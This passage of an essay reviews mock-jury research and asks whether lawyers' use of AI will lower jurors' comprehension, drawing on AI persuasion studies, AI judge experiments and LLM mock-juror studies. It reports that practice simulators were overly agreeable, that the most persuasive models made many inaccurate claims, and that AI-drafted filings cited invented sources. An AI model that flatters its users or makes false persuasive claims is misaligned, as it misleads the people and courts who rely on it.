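The dissertation also tested sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a strong case from a weak one, and found no evidence in the first study that diverse juries were better at it. This is the more important test for scientific evidence, because a jury that discusses a DNA match at length but gives a random-match probability of 1 in 100 the same weight as 1 in 1 million has not understood the evidence.

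Diversity of opinion may do more to correct factual errors. Half of Ellsworth's juries included two to four people whose opposition to the death penalty would have kept them off a real capital jury. In an earlier paper on this research, Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Ellsworth reported that these mixed juries remembered the evidence more accurately. A plausible reason is that jurors in Ellsworth's recordings tended to bring up the testimony that favored their own verdict, so jurors who all lean the same way have little reason to mention the rest.

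## What the findings predict when AI systems argue cases

The mock jurors in these studies heard arguments that people had written. Lawyers now prepare many of their cases with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the research may or may not predict how jurors will handle the resulting arguments.

### How advocates use AI in 2026

Most uses of AI in advocacy are out of the jury's sight. *AI and the Courts*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes lawyers using it to write search queries, identify claims and defenses, draft documents and organize arguments. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026) reports that one database lists 1,598 cases in which lawyers or litigants filed AI-drafted papers that cited invented sources.

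Lawyers also rehearse with AI. Neal Katyal, who argued the 2025 tariffs case *Learning Resources v. Trump* before the US Supreme Court, says a legal AI system called Harvey predicted much of what the justices would ask. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested similar simulators against transcripts of real arguments. Law students found the simulators' questions realistic. The questions broadly covered more than 60% of the legal issues the justices had raised, but even the best simulator covered at most 41% of the issues in detail. The simulators were also too agreeable, objecting less than 10% of the time when an advocate switched to the other side's position mid-argument.

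Systems that address a court directly are much rarer. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, representing himself in an employment dispute, played a New York appeals court a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his case. Legal Cheek's *AI avatar lawyer barred from US court* (2025) reports that the five judges quickly realized the speaker was not real. One judge pointed out that Dewald had talked to court staff for over 30 minutes and told him to turn off the video (Above the Law, 2025). Daniel Shin, who researches court technology, thinks lawyers are unlikely to try this because they could be disbarred, whereas people without lawyers usually get no warning about it (Fortune, 2025).

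No court appears to have let an AI system argue to a jury. For now, jurors are far more likely to hear a human lawyer present a case that AI helped prepare.

### The worrying argument

A pessimist about juries could reason as follows:

1. AI will make cases more complex, because it makes analyses, reports and arguments cheap to produce.
2. Complexity lowers jurors' comprehension.
3. Lower comprehension changes verdicts.
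4. The existing checks, such as opposing experts, notes, instructions and deliberation, will not keep up.

If all four premises are true, verdicts will depend less on the evidence as lawyers use more AI. The argument needs all four, so someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that they all hold at 24%.

### Whether AI will make cases more complex

Lawyers have a reason to add material to a case if it persuades people, and experiments on AI persuasion suggest that it can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. They told the models to use strategies such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective strategy was to give facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point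 scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who later practiced against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. Its checkable claims then fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

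Although AI cannot make a lawyer talk faster, this result does not show that courtrooms are safe. The slowed AI sent about 55 words every 92 seconds, or 36 a minute, while a lawyer speaks perhaps 150 words a minute. A typical full-speed conversation had six AI replies of about 294 words each, or some 1,760 words in total. A lawyer could read that aloud in about 12 minutes, well within a one-hour closing argument.

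The debaters also had to compose every message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text, whereas a trial lawyer has months to write a closing argument. AI may therefore add little to a good lawyer's closing argument but more to cross-examination, where the lawyer has to respond to an unexpected answer within seconds.

Judges also limit trial time and can exclude repetitive evidence, and lawyers already simplify what they show juries. AI is therefore more likely to increase the number of documents and expert analyses behind a case than the hours of testimony. This may still affect the jury if an expert presents the results of fifty analyses instead of two.

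### Whether complexity will lower comprehension

This premise has the best support, because heavy information loads and technical language both made evidence harder for mock jurors to process. The persuasion experiments involved heavy loads but not technical language. The AI persuaded people with many claims that were each easy to follow, such as what a policy had cost. An AI-assisted case could therefore overload jurors even if every idea in it were simple.

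People in the 2026 experiments did not feel overloaded. They rated their learning about 12 points out of 100 higher with the full-speed AI than with the slowed one. But how much they felt they had learned did not reliably reflect how much they had learned, as with the mock jurors who took the DNA tutorial. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. When more of their partner's claims were wrong, people were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

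The most persuasive methods in the 2025 study also produced more errors. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, or six or seven inaccurate claims in roughly nine minutes.

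The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the method works. When the researchers in the 2025 study told a model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive. A lawyer who replaced an AI system's false claims with true ones would therefore probably be just as persuasive, so both honest and dishonest lawyers have a reason to check its claims.

### Whether lower comprehension will change verdicts

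Jurors may discount what they cannot follow. Mock jurors typically treat very strong match statistics as if they were weak, so they are hard to overwhelm with numbers. In the national field experiment, complex evidence did not make juries disagree with judges more often. But human lawyers prepared those trials before 1994, so the data provide little evidence about trials with far more material.

Discounting protects jurors from bad evidence, but it can also produce the wrong verdict when the evidence is good. Suppose a juror in a toxic tort case thinks there is a 40% chance that the chemical caused the illness, and hears sound epidemiology with a likelihood ratio of 10. Her estimate should rise to 87%, and she should find for the plaintiff. If the defense's AI-assisted rebuttal confuses her so much that she treats the ratio as only 1.2, her estimate rises only to 44%, and she finds for the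 defendant. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, the defendant can win without convincing her of anything.

The persuasion results seem to conflict with the idea that jurors discount complex material, because people in those experiments were persuaded more when they received more information. Whether the findings conflict depends on why more claims are more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine from their 2026 data. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases people have to follow the claims, so an argument that jurors cannot follow should fail. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which might persuade even jurors who follow none of it.

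The persuasion experiments are hard to apply to juries for several reasons. Participants were changing their opinions about policy rather than deciding what had happened, and unlike jurors, they could talk back. In the 2025 study, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model had written. Those figures imply that the message had an effect of about 7 points, which is closer to what a speech to a silent jury might achieve. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That fading would not help a juror who votes the day after the closing argument, though it might matter for testimony early in a long trial.

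David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 study, expects its main finding to hold in court. According to a Temple Law School post, he said his team had not tested this directly, but that facts and evidence work best when people are paying attention, as he assumes jurors are. In line with the story model, the post advises lawyers to keep telling stories, because stories help jurors organize the evidence, and to use facts to win over those who lean the other way.

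### Whether the existing checks will keep up

The persuasion experiments had no opponent, the most important check on an advocate. In Schumann and Thompson's mock murder trial, the prosecutor's fallacy raised convictions only when the defense did not answer it. AI's advantage over debaters might also shrink if someone replied to its claims.

If an expert's report contains seven false claims and each takes three minutes to refute, the opposing lawyer needs 21 minutes to reply and may have to leave out something more important. Opposing experts have also made mock jurors more skeptical of both good and bad research. A side with a weak scientific case could exploit this by using AI to produce criticisms of every study its opponent cites.

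Deliberation may help less with an AI's errors than it usually does with factual mistakes. Jurors corrected one another's memories because they had all watched the same trial. If they all heard the same false claim and nobody challenged it, they will all remember it the same way, and their notes and notebooks would contain it too.

Courts have other protections that an online chat lacks. Expert witnesses testify under oath, the parties in American civil cases usually exchange expert reports before trial, and the judge can exclude unreliable testimony. The 1,598 cases of invented citations suggest that courts and opponents catch false claims, at least when they can check them by looking up a case, but a subtle error in a statistical model is much harder to find.

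AI could also do some of the checking. In the 2025 study, a language model that could search the web gave accuracy ratings close to those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A lawyer could run a similar system on an opponent's expert report weeks before the trial and decide which errors to point out to the jury.

### The case that AI will help jurors

AI could simplify evidence as well as add to it. An expert could ask it for a plainer explanation of a likelihood ratio, a table of expected matches for the relevant town, or a list of points laypeople are likely to misunderstand. AI could also make neutral tutorials, like the Australian one on DNA, cheap enough for ordinary trials, though someone would have to verify every sentence, and both sides would want a say in the content.

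Clear explanations seem to matter more to jurors than credentials. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three mock jury studies with 1,853 participants on "touch DNA", the traces people leave on things they handle. Only participants' satisfaction with the expert's explanation consistently predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, the verdict. The witness's degree, gender and hands-on contact with the evidence had no consistent effect on verdicts.

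This is good news if AI helps honest experts explain themselves, but AI can also make a flawed analysis clearer, and a satisfying explanation can be wrong. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure satisfaction partly because people know whether they are satisfied even when they can't judge whether an explanation is correct.

AI may also narrow the gap between rich and poor parties. Zhang and colleagues note that wealthy firms can hire former judges for practice arguments, while poorly funded lawyers cannot. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) suggests that litigants with little money could use AI models as a rough substitute for a mock jury. Whether the gap narrows depends on who gets the best systems. The 2026 persuasion paper raises the possibility that influence will go to whoever can afford the most capable AI, or to the companies that build it and decide what it will argue for.

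### AI judges and unequal advocates

The closest evidence on contests between unequal AI advocates comes from a study of AI judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then received the facts and two opposing arguments and made about 24,000 decisions in total.

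Each advocate argued for either side at random, so an advocate's skill was the only reason it should win more or less than half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how easily a judge was swayed with the formula

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of decisions. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, persuadability is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, which is how far its win rate is above 50%.

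Every AI judge could be persuaded. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of decisions. Judges had less of a preference for either side when the advocates were about equally good, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were. This supports the optimistic view that equal access to AI would cancel out much of its effect.

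A stronger advocate's success may be legitimate, because competent judges had disagreed about these cases and a good judge should respond to a better argument. The effect of order is harder to justify. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of decisions, depending on the judge.

Suttle and Lillis also had judges decide a case without any arguments, then gave them an argument for the opposite side. GPT-5 nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, changed its decision 82% of the time, although it had been among the judges least affected by an advocate's skill when both sides argued. They infer that the model could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so it chose almost at random when given two opposing arguments. Human jurors who hardly respond to a stronger argument may likewise be confused, or they may be holding to their own judgment,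 and researchers could not tell which from the verdicts alone.

The experiment doesn't show how persuadable juries are. The AI judges decided questions of law, while juries mostly decide questions of fact, and no human judges took the same test. Suttle notes that making that comparison would require experimenting on judges. But the results already matter for disputes that AI helps decide. In 2026, the American Arbitration Association launched a service in which an AI arbitrator leads and a person reviews its output.

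### Language models as mock jurors

If language models responded to evidence as jurors do, lawyers could rehearse with them and researchers could run mock jury studies cheaply. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* by repeating an experiment that Brandon Garrett and colleagues had run with people. In the case, a masked robber fired a shot into the floor of a store, and the main evidence against the defendant was an examiner's comparison of the bullet with his gun. Pompedda's team collected 5,600 responses from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, varying the examiner's wording, whether the defense cross-examined him, and whether the model first received a scientific report critical of firearm comparison.

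| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o: guilty verdicts | People: guilty verdicts | GPT-4o: average probability that he fired the gun | People: average probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Cannot exclude the defendant's gun | 0.3% | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Identified the bullet as fired by his gun | 12% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Identification in the Justice Department's wording | 19% | 62% | 63% | 69% |

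Overall, GPT-4o gave guilty verdicts in 9.4% of responses, compared with 50.4% for people. Their estimates of the probability of guilt were much closer, so they seem to differ mainly in how sure they must be before convicting. GPT-4o's verdicts fit the legal standard better, because a 62% chance of guilt leaves a great deal of reasonable doubt. But a defense lawyer who used GPT-4o as a practice jury would expect about one juror in eight to convict on a plain identification, though about six in ten people did, and she might advise her client to reject a good plea bargain.

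GPT-4o also responded more than people did to the examiner's wording. Across five ways of reporting a match, its guilty verdicts ranged from 6% to 19%, while people's ranged from 55% to 62%. According to CSAFE, the researchers concluded from the human experiment that many of the limits judges and prosecutors have placed on examiners' wording are unlikely to have the intended effect. A court that tested new wording only on language models could therefore adopt a reform that has no effect on juries.

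Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott is Not a Juror*, found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly and systematically failed to match how mock jurors interpreted redacted confessions. A model they trained further on mock juror data did much better. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) concludes that such models may decide more consistently than people but are not free of bias. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors stuck to their early impressions of a defendant, as people tend to, although the simulation left out group deliberation and most of the evidence in a trial.

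### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have put AI-made arguments before human mock jurors. Research on AI and jurors has mostly used AI as the juror or as the cause of the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), for example, 199 mock jurors divided the fault for an injury among the people involved and an AI system, and a third of them assigned some to the system.

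Researchers could test the pessimist's premises in a simulated lawsuit over a chemical and an illness. About twenty pairs of opposing lawyers would prepare the case, and the researchers would randomly decide which lawyers could use AI, so that neither side, one side or both sides had its help. Actors would deliver the arguments under the same time limits, so that the lawyers' voices would not influence the jurors. The researchers would also vary the epidemiology. In half of the trials the chemical would triple the risk of the disease, which implies a 67% chance that it caused a given plaintiff's illness. In the other half it would raise the risk by a fifth, which implies a 17% chance.

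The researchers would also edit some arguments into a dense version and a plain version with the same content, to separate the effect of complexity from everything else AI might change. The most informative measure would be the difference in how often juries found for the plaintiff when the evidence was strong and when it was weak.

| Premise | What to compare | Result that would count against the premise |
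| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes cases more complex | The number of claims and technical terms in arguments prepared with and without AI | AI-assisted arguments are no denser or harder |
| Complexity lowers comprehension | Test scores after the dense and plain versions | Scores are about the same |
| Lower comprehension changes verdicts | The gap between strong and weak evidence in the dense and plain versions | The gap is just as wide in the dense version |
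| Existing checks do not keep up | The gap in dense trials with and without notebooks, plain instructions and an opposing expert | The checks restore most of the gap |

A higher win rate for AI-assisted lawyers would not by itself show harm. If AI helped plaintiffs win more often only when their evidence was strong, it would have made juries more accurate. If it helped them equally whether their evidence was strong or weak, it would have made lawyers more persuasive without helping jurors tell strong cases from weak ones.

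The experiment would need about 170 juries in each of two groups, or some 2,700 people in juries of eight, to detect a fall in plaintiffs' wins from 65% to 50%. Measuring a change in the gap between groups would take more people. Researchers could start by asking participants for individual verdicts, as most mock jury studies do, and then have juries deliberate only in the comparisons where AI seemed to make a difference.
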